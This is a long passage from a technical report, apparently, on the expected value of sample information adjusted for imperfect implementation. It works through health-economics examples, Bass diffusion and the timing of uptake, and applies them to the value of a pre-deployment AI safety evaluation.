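A normal distribution suits an average over hundreds of patients. It does not suit an evaluation that ends in a flag or a pass. Anna Heath, a biostatistician at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, kept the idea of a response function and removed the normality assumption in *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation*, which a journal published in 2022. Let m_d be the share of people who now receive option d, and m_d(X) the share who would receive it after result X. Heath's formula is

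implementation-adjusted EVSI = E over X { Σ over d of m_d(X) × E[ NB(d, θ) | X ] } − Σ over d of m_d × E[ NB(d, θ) ].

For each possible result, the analyst multiplies each option's posterior expected net benefit by the share of people who would then receive that option, and adds up the products. The average of these sums over all results is the expected value of practice after the study. Subtracting the value of present practice, which is also a weighted sum, gives the value of the study. The ordinary EVSI replaces both weighted sums with maximums. It assumes that everyone takes the option that looks best, both with and without the study, and the two formulas agree when this is true.

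When there are only two options, a little algebra divides the value into two parts. Write b(X) for the incremental net benefit of the new option after result X and m(X) for its uptake, with b₀ and m₀ for their present values. Then

implementation-adjusted EVSI = (average of m(X) − m₀) × b₀ + covariance of m(X) and b(X).

The first part is the change in average uptake, valued using present evidence. The covariance measures how closely uptake follows the findings, and it is positive when people use the new option more after favourable results. For CADET-Hp, the first part is about $34 per patient, or $47m over the 1.4 million patients who would need treatment after the trial. Most of the trial's value therefore comes from wider use of a treatment that already looked better.

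If uptake after the study is the same for every result, the covariance is zero and only the first part is left. Heath writes that the measure then "computes the value of improving implementation", which is correct if the fixed level of uptake differs from today's. If it is the same as today's, both parts are zero and the study is worth nothing.

Heath follows Willan and Eckermann in making the uptake of option d, m_d(X), a function of p_d(X), the probability that d is the best option given the result X. The analyst chooses the function's shape. For example, if doctors are reluctant to leave an established treatment, a new one might need a high probability of being best before anyone used it.

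### The calculation by nested simulation

Without normality there is usually no exact solution, so the analyst simulates the study many times. The direct method puts one simulation inside another:

1. Draw a possible truth θ from the prior, and simulate the data that the study would produce if θ were true. Repeat this S times to get S imaginary studies.
2. For each imaginary study, draw R values of θ from the posterior, and run the decision model on each to find the net benefit of every option.
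3. Average the R net benefits of each option. This gives its posterior expected net benefit, μ_d(X).
4. Count the share of the R draws in which each option came out best. This gives p_d(X).
5. Convert each p_d(X) into uptake m_d(X) with the response function, multiply by μ_d(X), and add over the options.
6. Average the S sums and subtract the value of present practice.

An ordinary EVSI calculation needs only the averages from the third step, since the decision-maker picks the option with the highest average. The fourth step is new. Two results can lead to the same expected net benefit with very different levels of uncertainty, and the response function treats them differently.

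The method works for any decision model and any study design, but it is slow. Heath used 5,000 imaginary studies with 10,000 draws each, which means running the model 50 million times. If a single run took a tenth of a second, the calculation would last 58 days.

### A faster method

*Moment matching* avoids most of those runs. The variance of net benefit under the prior equals the average variance that would remain after the study, plus the variance of the posterior means across possible studies. In the CADET-Hp example, the variance is 5,345 before the trial and about 1,225 after it, so the posterior means have a variance of about 4,120, or a standard deviation of $64. An analyst can therefore estimate the average remaining variance from a few imaginary studies and use it to work out how widely the posterior means would spread over thousands of them.

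In Heath's version the steps are as follows:

1. Run the model on S draws from the prior. Use regression to estimate how expected net benefit depends on the quantities that the study would measure. The S fitted values show what the posterior means would be if the study measured those quantities perfectly.
2. Choose Q points spread evenly through the likely range of those quantities, usually 30 to 50 of them, and simulate one set of data at each.
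3. For each of the Q datasets, draw R values from the posterior and run the model. Record the mean and variance of the net benefits, and how often each option is best.
4. Average the Q variances and subtract the result from the prior variance. The difference is the variance that the posterior means ought to have.
5. Pull the S fitted values towards their average until their variance matches. A real study reveals less than a perfect one, so its posterior means must lie closer together.
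6. Fit a curve through the Q pairs of posterior mean and probability of being best.
7. Read a probability off the curve for each of the S means, convert it into uptake, and finish as in the nested method.

The ordinary version of moment matching ends at the fifth step, because it needs nothing beyond the means. Heath added the last two. For the curve in the sixth step she chose a generalised logistic function,

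p = (A + e^(−Bμ))^(−v),

where A, B and v are constants that the analyst estimates from the Q pairs (this v is unrelated to the variance above). The function is smooth, and it rises with μ as a probability of being best should.

To choose a sample size, the analyst gives each of the Q datasets a different number of patients, N, and replaces B in the curve with B × N^u, where u is a fourth constant. A larger N makes the curve steeper, because the same advantage is more convincing when it comes from more patients. One run then gives the value of the study at every size in the range.

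### Three proposed studies

Heath tested both methods on a textbook decision between standard care and a new treatment. Patients risk a serious medical event, which would lower their quality of life for the 30 years they have left and cost $200,000 to treat. The new treatment costs $15,000 and cuts the average risk of the event from 15% to 4.4%. But about a quarter of the people who take it are expected to suffer side effects. Each side effect costs $100,000 and takes away the equivalent of one year in full health, which is worth $75,000 in the model.

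These gains and losses nearly cancel. The expected net benefit per person is $2,159,300 with standard care and $2,164,900 with the new treatment, and the probability that the new treatment is better is only 57%. Heath assumed that fear of side effects keeps clinicians from using it at all at present. They would begin to adopt it once the probability passed 60%, and uptake would then rise in a straight line:

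m = 0 if p is below 0.6, and m = 2.5 × (p − 0.6) otherwise.

At a probability of 80%, half of patients would receive the new treatment, and at 100% all of them would. The example assumes that uptake reaches its new level immediately and stays there.

The table shows the implementation-adjusted EVSI per person for three possible studies.

| Study | What it would measure | Nested simulation | Moment matching |
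|---|---|---|---|
| 60 patients on the new treatment | How often side effects occur | $6,086 | $6,013 |
| 100 people who have had the event | Their quality of life | $1,924 | $1,849 |
| Randomised trial with 200 patients per arm | How well the treatment prevents the event | $1,778 | $1,669 |

The smallest study is worth over three times as much as either of the others. Side effects are expensive, and the prior for how often they occur contains only about as much information as data from a dozen patients, so 60 more patients can change the estimate a great deal.

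The two methods differ by at most about 6%. Heath attributes some difference to chance, which affects any simulation. Moment matching gave the lower figure all three times, but three cases are too few to show a bias. It took 2.1 seconds instead of 12 for each of the first two studies, and 4.7 seconds instead of 272 for the randomised trial, making it roughly 6 to 60 times faster. Fitting the curve took about two seconds of each run. With a slower decision model, those two seconds would hardly matter, and the speedup would approach a factor of 100, because moment matching needs only a hundredth as many model runs.

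Another option, not shown in the table, is to move every patient to the new treatment today without a study. On present evidence, this would gain $2,164,900 − $2,159,300 = $5,600 per person. This gain is the EVPIM, and it is about three times the value of either the second or the third study. The side-effects study is worth more than the EVPIM, but by less than $500 per person, before subtracting the study's cost. Clinicians in the example won't all switch on their own, and a campaign to persuade them would cost money and might fail. But part of each study's value comes from persuading them, so a funder should ask whether something cheaper could do the same. Whether adjusting for uptake makes a study look better or worse than its ordinary EVSI depends heavily on whether the baseline is current practice or a full switch to the new treatment.

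### Flags, passes and planned deployments

For an AI release, m(X) is the share of the planned deployment that goes ahead after result X. The running example has two possible results, so m(flag) and m(pass) describe the developer's response completely. Deploying contributes −39 under a flag and +69 under a pass, and holding contributes nothing. If the developer would otherwise deploy in full, which is worth 30, Heath's formula becomes

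implementation-adjusted EVSI = −39 × m(flag) + 69 × m(pass) − 30.

The evaluation is worth the full 39 if the developer holds back every model it flags and deploys every model that passes. It is worth zero if the developer deploys regardless of the result. If the developer holds back only half of the flagged models, the evaluation is worth 19.5, just less than its cost of 20. Cutting every deployment by a fifth, whatever the evaluation finds, is worse than not responding at all. The value is then −6, because the developer loses more by limiting safe models than it gains by limiting dangerous ones.

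The formula gives the same answer whether m is the probability of a full release or the fraction of customers who get access, although the two may do different amounts of harm. If a hold could mean a delay, restricted access or extra safeguards, listing each as a separate option, with its own net benefit and m_d(X), is better than treating them all as fractions of one hold.

The response function can also change which evaluation is best to run. Suppose a developer approaches holding the way Heath's clinicians approach the new drug. It holds nothing until the probability of danger passes 60%, and then holds a share that rises in a straight line to 100%. The best response would be to hold everything once the probability passes 14%. The table compares the original evaluation with two improved versions, one that catches every dangerous model and one that raises fewer false alarms.

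| Dangerous models flagged | Safe models flagged | Probability of danger after a flag | EVSI | Share held after a flag | Adjusted EVSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 47% | 39 | 0% | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 53% | 51 | 0% | 0 |
| 80% | 2% | 82% | 46 | 54% | 25 |

The evaluation that catches every dangerous model is worthless to this developer, although it is the best of these by the ordinary calculation, because even its flags leave too much doubt to trigger a hold. Only the evaluation with fewer false alarms has any value, and it is worth buying at a price of 20. In the ordinary calculation, a false alarm loses only the benefit of one safe release, but here false alarms also make every true flag less convincing.

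### Where the response function comes from

The method's weak point is that nobody can observe m(X) before the study, so the analyst must assume it or elicit it from people who know the decision-makers. Heath made up the 60% threshold and the straight line for illustration, and expects real response functions to be more complicated. Grimm and colleagues elicited adoption curves from experts, but someone would have to estimate the curves again to find out how they change with the strength of the evidence.

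Analysts can try different response functions with little extra computation, since they can reuse the simulated probabilities and change only the last steps. Deciding which functions are plausible enough to try is harder, and the choice can reverse the conclusion about whether a study is worth running. In the CADET-Hp example, suppose that uptake began at a 50% probability and was complete at 90%, instead of 75% and 99%. Present uptake would then be about 93%, so the trial with 486 patients per arm could raise it only a little. By the same formulas, the trial would cost more than it returned.

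People may also respond to something other than the probability that an option has the highest net benefit. Doctors may look at the main clinical outcome, or at safety alone. Heath suggests basing uptake on the probability that a treatment is effective, or that it is safe, which needs only a small change to the fourth step of the nested method. Developers might similarly respond to how alarming a demonstrated ability looks, whatever it implies about the overall probability of harm.

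In *Health Technology Decision-Making in an Imperfect World*, Heath, Brennan and Grimm call linking evidence to uptake "challenging but crucial", and find that analysts rarely use methods of this kind. The task is easier for AI releases in one respect, because an evaluator can ask a single developer what it would do after a flag, though the developer may later do something else. An evaluator who doubts the answer can calculate the smallest response that would justify the cost of the evaluation. If the developer deploys in full after a pass, the original evaluation is worth its cost of 20 only if a flag would lead the developer to hold back at least 20/39, or about 51%, of its planned deployment. Judging whether a developer would hold back that much is easier than estimating its whole response function.

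## Does incomplete implementation lower or raise the value of a study?

Incomplete implementation can lower or raise a study's value. In the running example, holding back only half of a flagged release halves the evaluation's value. In Willan's indigestion example, incomplete implementation turned a trial that was not worth running into one worth tens of millions of dollars. Health economists argued about the direction of the effect in the journal *Medical Decision Making* in 2016 and 2017.

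### The dispute over a lung cancer trial

Andronis and Barton argue that the ordinary EVSI overestimates the value of research when implementation is imperfect. In their lung cancer example, adjusting for this cut the trial's value from £24.99m to £8.04m.

Eckermann and Willan (2016), in *Expected Value of Sample Information with Imperfect Implementation*, argued that Andronis and Barton had used the wrong baseline for the ordinary EVSI by assuming that patients would get the worst option without the trial. Andronis and Barton (2016), in *Adjusting Expected Value of Sample Information Using Realistic Expectations around Implementation*, replied that they had not assumed this. Their EVSI of £24.99m is the gain over £293.12m, the value of giving every patient cisplatin, the best option on current evidence.

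They are right on that point, but their reply covers only the ordinary EVSI. The adjusted figure of £8.04m is the gain over present practice, which is worth £284.08m and in which half of the patients get each drug. The ordinary EVSI instead assumes that every patient would have received cisplatin without the trial. A perfect response to the trial would gain £34.03m over present practice. The slow, partial response loses £25.99m of that gain, and the ordinary EVSI leaves out £9.04m of it because of its different baseline. The £16.95m difference between the two figures is the first of these amounts minus the second.

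Andronis and Barton also argue that the value with improved implementation must lie between the values with current and with perfect implementation. That is true of practice after the trial, but not of the gain from the trial. If 90% of patients moved to the favoured drug as soon as the trial reported, the gain over present practice would be about £27.2m. This is more than the ordinary £24.99m, even though a tenth of patients would still be on the wrong drug. The two figures would be equal if about 87% of patients moved.

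A general rule follows from the cells of Andronis and Barton's table. The adjusted EVSI is O − A and the ordinary one is L − C, so

adjusted EVSI − ordinary EVSI = (C − A) − (L − O).

The loss from incomplete implementation is C − A without the trial and L − O with it. Incomplete implementation raises the value of a study if the study reduces this loss, and lowers the value if the study increases it. In the lung cancer example, the loss grows from £9.04m to £25.99m because the trial increases the benefit that patients can miss.

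If people would take the best action on present evidence even without a study, C equals A, and an incomplete response can only lower the study's value. An incomplete response can never raise the value by more than C − A, the EVPIM, because L is never below O.

### A screening test for preterm birth

The economists Grimm, Dixon and Stevens have argued both that incomplete implementation lowers the value of a study and that it raises it. In *Are we over-estimating the value of further research?*, they reviewed 29 analyses that had scaled up the value of information to a whole population. Analysts implicitly assumed 100% uptake in 27 of them and used figures between 50% and 67% in the other two. They concluded that most published values were probably too high, since fewer patients would benefit than the analysts had counted.

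If 60% of patients always get whichever treatment looks best and the other 40% stay on an old treatment regardless of the evidence, it is correct to multiply a study's value by the 60% uptake. The study is then worth 60% of its ordinary EVSI. This calculation assumes that none of the 40% switch because of the study itself.

Grimm and colleagues included that possibility in their 2017 paper and concluded that the ordinary EVSI understates the value of research. They used the example of a real but anonymised screening test, still in development, for women at risk of giving birth too early. Women who test positive receive a treatment that may prevent early birth. Compared with an existing test, the new one was expected to save £215 per woman and bring a very small health gain. There was only about a 3% chance that the existing test was better value, and a less than 1% chance that no screening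 was better.

The analysts considered two possible studies with 300 patients each. An accuracy study would measure how well the test predicts preterm birth, and a treatment study would measure how well women respond to treatment after a positive result. To forecast uptake, they asked three experts for their beliefs about the total number of adoptions the test could reach, the number in the first period, and the time until adoption peaked. They pooled the answers and fitted the Bass model, a standard S-shaped curve for the spread of a new product. They repeated this for four scenarios: neither study, each study alone, and both. The baseline, with neither study, therefore allowed uptake to change without new research.

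The experts expected adoption to be slow and to stop at about 30% of the desirable level, even though the evidence already favoured the test. One barrier was that the organisations paying for the test would not receive the savings from it. Over five years, with about 20,000 women affected each year, the EVPIM was £33.1m. Removing all uncertainty about the test was worth only £223,527. The analysts also estimated that perfect information would recover £3.75m of the EVPIM, or about 11%, by leading more people to adopt the test.

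The next table shows what they calculated for the two studies over five years.

| | Accuracy study | Treatment study |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EVSI | £0 | £2,491 |
| Gain from better uptake | £100,551 | £169,203 |
| Total | £100,551 | £171,694 |

Nearly all of the studies' value comes from increased uptake. The studies could hardly change anyone's view of which test is best, but the experts expected them to speed up its adoption. Most of the gain from uptake comes from the test being used earlier. When the analysts ignored timing and compared only the maximum levels of adoption, the uptake gain from the accuracy study fell from £9.11 to £1.97 per woman.

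Grimm and colleagues judged that neither study was worth running at an assumed cost of £300,000, but that judgment depends on a doubtful step. The £9.11 is already an average over all eligible women, including the majority who would not get the new test, because the formula weights each option by its share of patients. Multiplying it by 20,000 women gives about £182,000 a year. Grimm and colleagues report £22,421 because they count the gain only for women who receive the new test, which adjusts for uptake a second time. Without that second adjustment, the five-year gains would be roughly £0.85m for the accuracy study and £1.28m for the treatment study, and both would be well worth £300,000. The correction strengthens their claim that improved uptake can make a study valuable when its ordinary EVSI is close to zero.

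### Can the two gains be added?

Grimm and colleagues calculate the "expected value of research" by adding the gain from better uptake to the full ordinary EVSI. They describe the two as independent because EVSI comes from making a better choice, while the uptake gain comes from carrying out that choice more widely. They model this formula on the sum of EVPI and EVPIM.

The earlier sum works because its first step runs from A to C and its second from C to D. In the new sum, the steps don't meet. The uptake gain runs from A to M, the value of improved but still imperfect implementation on current evidence, while the ordinary EVSI starts at C, where implementation is already perfect. The steps meet only if M equals C, which would mean that the study raised uptake to 100%. The rule therefore still assumes the perfect response that it was meant to drop. In the preterm birth case, the experts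 expected uptake to stop at about 30%.

The error hardly matters there because the ordinary EVSI is at most 1.5% of the total. It would matter a great deal for the lung cancer trial. Under this rule, the trial would be worth at least £24.99m, plus any gain in uptake, even though most patients would respond late or not at all. A £10m trial would again look like a good investment.

In the running example, suppose the developer will deploy regardless of what the evaluation finds. Uptake does not change, so the uptake gain is zero. Adding the ordinary EVSI gives a total of 39, even though the evaluation's true value to this developer is zero.

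Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the effect of different results on uptake, and provide a second formula that includes it. *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* points out that this second formula for the uptake gain is the same as the implementation-adjusted EVSI, so it already includes the value of responding to the findings. Grimm and colleagues still add the ordinary EVSI to it, and Heath does not rule this out either. For a developer who responds perfectly to the evaluation, the sum would be 39 + 39 = 78, which cannot be right because perfect information would be worth only 60 to the same developer.

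Grimm and colleagues' criticism of Andronis and Barton goes too far for a related reason. They write that the implementation-adjusted EVSI has nothing to do with reducing uncertainty about the decision. But £5.84m of the lung cancer trial's £8.04m value depends on the trial's findings, because without them nobody would know when to move patients to carboplatin.

At a conference in November 2024, Grimm, Heath and Alan Brennan presented a common framework that sorts seven measures into three groups by their assumptions. Traditional measures of information value assume that everyone takes the best option. Traditional measures of implementation value assume that no new information arrives, or that it does not reduce uncertainty. The remaining measures let information and uptake change together, and require a direct link between the strength of the evidence and uptake. On this classification,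 the 2017 rule adds a measure from the first group to one from the second, even though their assumptions conflict.

### Separating the response from the shift

A funder choosing between a study and a campaign still needs two separate figures. For two options, the covariance formula gives both without double counting.

Its derivation is short. For an AI release, b(X) is the expected net benefit of deploying instead of holding, m(X) is the share deployed, and b₀ and m₀ are their values without the evaluation. Whatever holding is worth cancels out, which leaves

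value = E[ m(X) × b(X) ] − m₀ × b₀.

The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the developer's estimates after the evaluation must average out to b₀. Therefore

value = Cov( m(X), b(X) ) + ( E[ m(X) ] − m₀ ) × b₀.

The covariance is the value of responding to the evidence, and the rest is the value of a general shift in deployment. The baseline m₀ appears only in the value of the shift.

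In the running example, deploying has an expected net benefit of about −229 after a flag, +83 after a pass, and 30 on average. With only two possible results, the covariance simplifies to

Cov = 44.1 × [ m(pass) − m(flag) ].

A developer who deploys every model that passes the evaluation and holds every model it flags gets the full 44.1. Average deployment is then 83%. If the developer would otherwise have deployed in full, the shift is (0.83 − 1) × 30 = −5.1, and the total is 39, as before. The shift is negative because holding flagged models reduces deployment, which has positive value on present evidence.

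The table shows how the total changes with the baseline and with the response to a flag. In the weaker response, the developer acts late and only in part, and so holds back 37.5% of the planned deployment. In every row the developer deploys in full after a pass, and the ordinary EVSI is 39.

| Deployment without the evaluation | Held back after a flag | Response to evidence | General shift | Adjusted EVSI |
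|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 44.1 | −5.1 | 39 |
| Half | 100% | 44.1 | +9.9 | 54 |
| None | 100% | 44.1 | +24.9 | 69 |
| Full | 37.5% | 16.5 | −1.9 | 14.6 |
| Half | 37.5% | 16.5 | +13.1 | 29.6 |
| None | 37.5% | 16.5 | +28.1 | 44.6 |

A weaker response to a flag lowers the study's value by 24.4 under every baseline. A baseline with less deployment raises the value, because full deployment is the best option on present evidence and anything less gives up part of the 30. If the baseline is half deployment, the adjusted value exceeds the ordinary one when the developer holds back more than about 62% after a flag. If the baseline is full deployment, the adjusted value cannot exceed 39, however the developer responds.

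Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about their own cases. Willan's trial had a large positive shift because most patients were not yet receiving the treatment that looked better. A developer who already plans to deploy in full has no similar room to increase use.

Little is known, even in medicine, about how strongly practice responds to evidence. Carrandi, Grove and colleagues, in *Advancing Value of Information Methods*, note that existing methods assume either no relationship between evidence and uptake or a positive one, and that nobody had tested these assumptions. They explored the question in two trials, one of COVID-19 treatments. Uptake depended on the strength of the evidence but also on cost, available resources and how practical the change was. Practice changed quickly during the pandemic despite the lack of earlier knowledge, so the pandemic is a poor guide to ordinary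 times.

### Choosing the baseline

Whether an evaluation is worth buying can depend on the baseline, which is what the developer would do without it. With the weaker response, the evaluation is worth 14.6 to a developer who would otherwise deploy in full, which is less than its cost of 20. It is worth 29.6 to a developer who would otherwise deploy to half of the planned customers. Given the same result, whether a flag or a pass, the two developers act identically.

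The baseline should be what would happen if nobody ran the evaluation, which may differ from current practice. A new medical test may spread without further research, as the experts in the preterm birth study expected. An AI developer's current release plan may also be a poor baseline, because the developer may have written it expecting an evaluation. For example, a developer that plans to start with half of its customers and admit the rest after a pass might not stay at half without an evaluation.

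Even when half deployment is the true baseline, a buyer should consider whether the developer could be persuaded to deploy fully without the evaluation. On present evidence, moving from half to full deployment without a test is worth 15. If the developer could be persuaded to do that for free, the evaluation would add only 14.6, its value from a full-deployment baseline. If only a pass would persuade the developer, the evaluation adds the full 29.6.

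Comparing an evaluation with no deployment can make an uninformative test look valuable. Suppose a company has a rule against releasing any model without an evaluation. An empty test that passed every model would then be worth 30, because it would permit a release worth 30 on average. Its ordinary EVSI and covariance are both zero, so its entire value comes from a general shift toward release, which the company could get by dropping the rule.

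If the model instead had a 50% chance of being dangerous, the empty test would be worth −250, because it would lead the company to release a model it was right to hold back. The original evaluation could also do harm, because the risk would be too high for release even after a pass. If the company treated a pass as permission to deploy anyway, responding to the evidence would add 122.5 but the extra deployment would subtract 137.5, making the evaluation worth −15.

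## Delay, slow uptake and the short life of a model

In the weaker response to a flag, the developer holds back 37.5% of the planned deployment on average over time. It changes nothing for the first three months after release, then tightens access step by step. Using the average is good enough if every month of deployment does the same amount of good or harm. Otherwise the calculation has to follow the response month by month.

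### Adding up the periods

Split the time horizon into periods t, such as months or years. Let N_t be the number of people whom the decision affects in period t, and r the discount rate, which makes later benefits count for less. Uptake m(X) and incremental net benefit b(X) now take a subscript for the period, and m⁰_t is uptake in that period without the study. Then

value = Σ over t of [ N_t / (1 + r)^t ] × { E over X [ m_t(X) × b_t(X) ] − m⁰_t × E over X [ b_t(X) ] }.

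Until people respond, m_t(X) equals m⁰_t for every result, so those periods add nothing to the evaluation's value. The value therefore depends on how many people the decision affects, and how much is at stake for each of them, after the response begins.

Discounting matters in medicine, where results can stay useful for decades. At 3% a year, the rate that Swedish guidelines set, a benefit twenty years away counts for 55% of the same benefit today. Discounting makes almost no difference over the single year of the running example, so the figures below leave it out.

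### The Bass curve

Analysts need a forecast of uptake in each period. The Bass model, which Grimm and colleagues used for the preterm birth test, comes from marketing, where Frank Bass published it in 1969. It has two kinds of buyer, as Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, explain. Innovators adopt on their own initiative, and imitators adopt because others have. If F(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, then

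dF/dt = (1 − F) × (p + qF).

The factor 1 − F is the share who have yet to adopt. The second factor is the rate at which they do so, which starts at p and rises towards p + q as there are more people to imitate. Starting from F = 0, the solution is

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p) e^(−(p+q)t)).

This curve is S-shaped. When q is larger than p, adoption is fastest at time ln(q/p)/(p + q). Uptake in the whole population is F(t) multiplied by a ceiling, the share of people who will ever adopt.

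With p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year, which are about average for consumer products, 4% of eventual adopters have adopted after one year, 33% after five and 81% after ten. Adoption averages 13% over the first five years. If a study's findings mattered for five years and spread at this pace, the study would therefore do about an eighth as much good as it would if everyone responded at once.

Medicines can spread at a similar pace. *Nation-scale adoption of new medicines by doctors* (Dunn, Braithwaite and colleagues, 2012) fitted the curve to monthly prescriptions of 103 drugs in Australia. The median drug took 8.2 years to reach 95% of its highest monthly volume, and the middle half took between 4.9 and 12.1 years. Imitation dominated for 84 of the drugs, and these spread faster than the rest. But the curve described past adoption better than it could have predicted it, because neither the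 type of drug nor its order of entry explained the differences between drugs. Fast adoption was also not always warranted. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that its maker later withdrew over safety, took only 1.75 years.

The Bass curve describes adoption across a large group, but usually only one developer makes a release decision. How quickly that developer responds to a flag depends on who reads the finding, how long a new safeguard takes to build and how much notice customers get. The curve is better suited to estimating how many people use the model each month, N_t in the formula.

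### Slow, low and delayed

A poor response can start late, climb slowly or stop short, and the remedies differ. Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues (2020), in *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation*, split the loss accordingly. Their case is ticagrelor, a drug that prevents blood clots after a heart attack, in Sweden between 2011 and 2015. Compared with the older drug, clopidogrel, it added 0.13 quality-adjusted life-years per patient for an extra SEK 3,243 (about £290), which made it clearly good value. With ρ_t for the share of eligible patients who received it in year t, the loss from incomplete use is

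loss = Σ over t of [ N_t / (1 + r)^t ] × (1 − ρ_t) × b_t.

Summed over the years, the EVPIM came to 2,941 quality-adjusted life-years, almost as many as the 3,168 that the drug actually delivered.

European regulators approved ticagrelor in December 2010. Sweden agreed to pay for it in June 2011 and added it to the national treatment guidelines in December 2011. Use rose quickly only after that, reaching 79% of eligible patients. Johannesen and colleagues count the loss before the rise as delay, the gap between actual use and 79% during the rise as the loss from slowness, and the gap between 79% and 100% as the loss from a low ceiling.

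The same split works for the running example, in which the model is in service for 12 months. After a flag, nothing changes for three months. The restriction then rises evenly to 60% over the next three months and stays there. This response loses 24.4 of the evaluation's full value of 39.

| Cause of the loss | Ticagrelor, life-years | Share | Running example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1,297 | 44% | 9.75 | 40% |
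| Low ceiling | 1,000 | 34% | 11.7 | 48% |
| Slowness | 644 | 22% | 2.9 | 12% |
| Total | 2,941 | 100% | 24.4 | 100% |

In the example, the delay loses a full hold for three of the twelve months, which is a quarter of 39. The low ceiling loses 40% of a hold for the other nine months. Slow uptake loses an average of 30% of a hold during the three months of the climb.

For ticagrelor, whether delay or the ceiling on use ranks as the larger cause of loss depends on how the losses are counted. Johannesen and colleagues attribute all 1,297 life-years lost before the guidelines changed to delay. An earlier start alone would have recovered only 1,026 of them, because use would still have levelled off at 79%. Recovering the other 271 would also have required a higher ceiling. If those 271 are counted under the ceiling instead, the ceiling becomes the largest cause, at 43% of the loss against 35%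 for delay.

For the same reason, the split does not measure the gain from fixing only one fault. In the running example, those gains are as follows.

| Change to the response | Average share held back | Value of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 14.6 |
| The climb begins at release | 52.5% | 20.5 |
| Restriction jumps to 60% after three months | 45% | 17.6 |
| Restriction climbs to 100% instead of 60% | 62.5% | 24.4 |
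| All three changes | 100% | 39 |

Removing the delay adds 5.9, which is well below the 9.75 in the split but just enough to make the evaluation worth its cost of 20. Raising the ceiling would add more. The three changes add a total of 18.5 when each is made alone and 24.4 when all are made together, because an early start is worth more when the restriction is tighter.

Regional differences within Sweden suggest that the country's low peak in uptake was avoidable. Uptake of ticagrelor reached 94% in the region that used it most, and the country would have gained 1,138 life-years if it had matched the leading region in every year. It is harder to judge whether the delay was avoidable, because about half of the resulting loss arose while the authorities were deciding whether to pay for the drug. Johannesen and colleagues warn against simply hurrying such assessments, which exist to keep out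 treatments that are not worth having.

Pressing a developer to respond better also becomes less valuable over time. *Estimating the Cost-Effectiveness of Implementation* (Whyte, Dixon and Faria, 2016) found that encouraging doctors in England to use a blood test for suspected heart failure became less valuable as the test's use spread without encouragement. In the running example, forcing an immediate full hold on a flagged model would add 24.4 at release, 14.6 three months later and only 7.8 after six months, because by then the developer would already be restricting the model and half of its service life would be over.

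### When the harm comes early

So far the good and harm of deployment have been spread evenly over the year. A dangerous model may do much of its harm at the start, before anyone has fixed the weaknesses that it helps attackers to find. In the example, a full hold after a flag avoids an expected loss of 48 and gives up an expected gain of 9. If a late response prevents a share h of the harm and gives up a share g of the benefit, then

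value = 48h − 9g.

With an even spread, h and g are both 37.5%, and the value is 18 − 3.4 = 14.6. Suppose instead that half of the harm falls in the first month and the rest is spread over the other eleven months. The response prevents none of the first month's harm and about 41% of the later harm, so h falls to 20%. The benefit given up stays at 3.4, and the value drops to 6.4.

If all the harm falls at release, h is zero and the value is −3.4, because the developer gives up benefit from safe models and prevents no harm. Harm may fall this way when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since anyone can then copy them and run the model without the developer. People using the copies would still get some of the benefit, so the loss might be smaller than 3.4. A developer who understood this would leave the published model alone, and the evaluation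 would be worth zero before subtracting its cost.

The next table adds two responses. In one, the developer holds every flagged model before release. In the other, it releases the model and withdraws it completely one month later.

| Timing of harm | Hold before release | Withdrawal after one month | Slow, partial response |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to steadily growing use | 39 | 38.7 | 20.0 |
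| Even over 12 months | 39 | 35.8 | 14.6 |
| Half in the first month | 39 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| All at release | 39 | −8.3 | −3.4 |

In the first row, use is assumed to grow linearly from zero, with benefit and harm both proportional to it. Responding late then makes little difference, because few people use the model in the early months.

Timing makes no difference to a hold before release, but for the other responses it can matter more than thoroughness. If half of the harm occurs in the first month, withdrawing the model completely at the end of that month loses more than half of the evaluation's value. If all of the harm occurs at release, the more thorough of the two late responses is worse because it gives up more benefit.

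An analyst needs to know what kind of harm an evaluation tests for, because that affects how much harm a late response can still prevent. A model that gives bad medical advice does harm repeatedly, so restricting access after six months still protects later users. But if a model helps someone carry out a single large attack, all of the harm may happen in one day, before any restriction takes effect.

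### How long a model stays in service

The findings of medical studies have more time to be useful. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, a tutorial for health economists, reports that analysts have used time horizons of 5 to 15 years. Grimm and colleagues chose five years for the preterm birth test because medical devices change quickly. In *The Half-Life of Truth*, Philips, Claxton and Palmer (2008) criticise such figures as seemingly arbitrary. They prefer to model future changes in technology, prices and evidence directly, rather than use a horizon as a proxy for them. When they did this, they found that the total value of resolving the uncertainty in a decision could rise or fall over time, but the part that present research could address tended to decline.

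An AI model's retirement date gives at least a rough horizon. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists these dates for its Claude models. The dates used here for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 come from *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from Make, a software company whose customers used them. The table below measures each model's service life from the date in its technical name, which can be slightly earlier than its release. The last column shows what the evaluation in the running example would be worth over each service life, with the same slow, partial response and the same total payoffs, spread evenly.

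| Model | Dated | Retirement date | Months | Value of the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 | 19.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | February 2026 | 16 | 16.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 | 15.3 |

The evaluation does not recover its cost of 20 at any of these lifetimes. For it to do so, the model would have to stay in service for about 31 months. A six-month wait for a finished response uses up half of a one-year life but only a tenth of the five years that Grimm and colleagues assumed.

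Anthropic generally promises about a year of service, and the later dates on its list run to September 2027. Other developers may keep their models longer. Published weights have no retirement date, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

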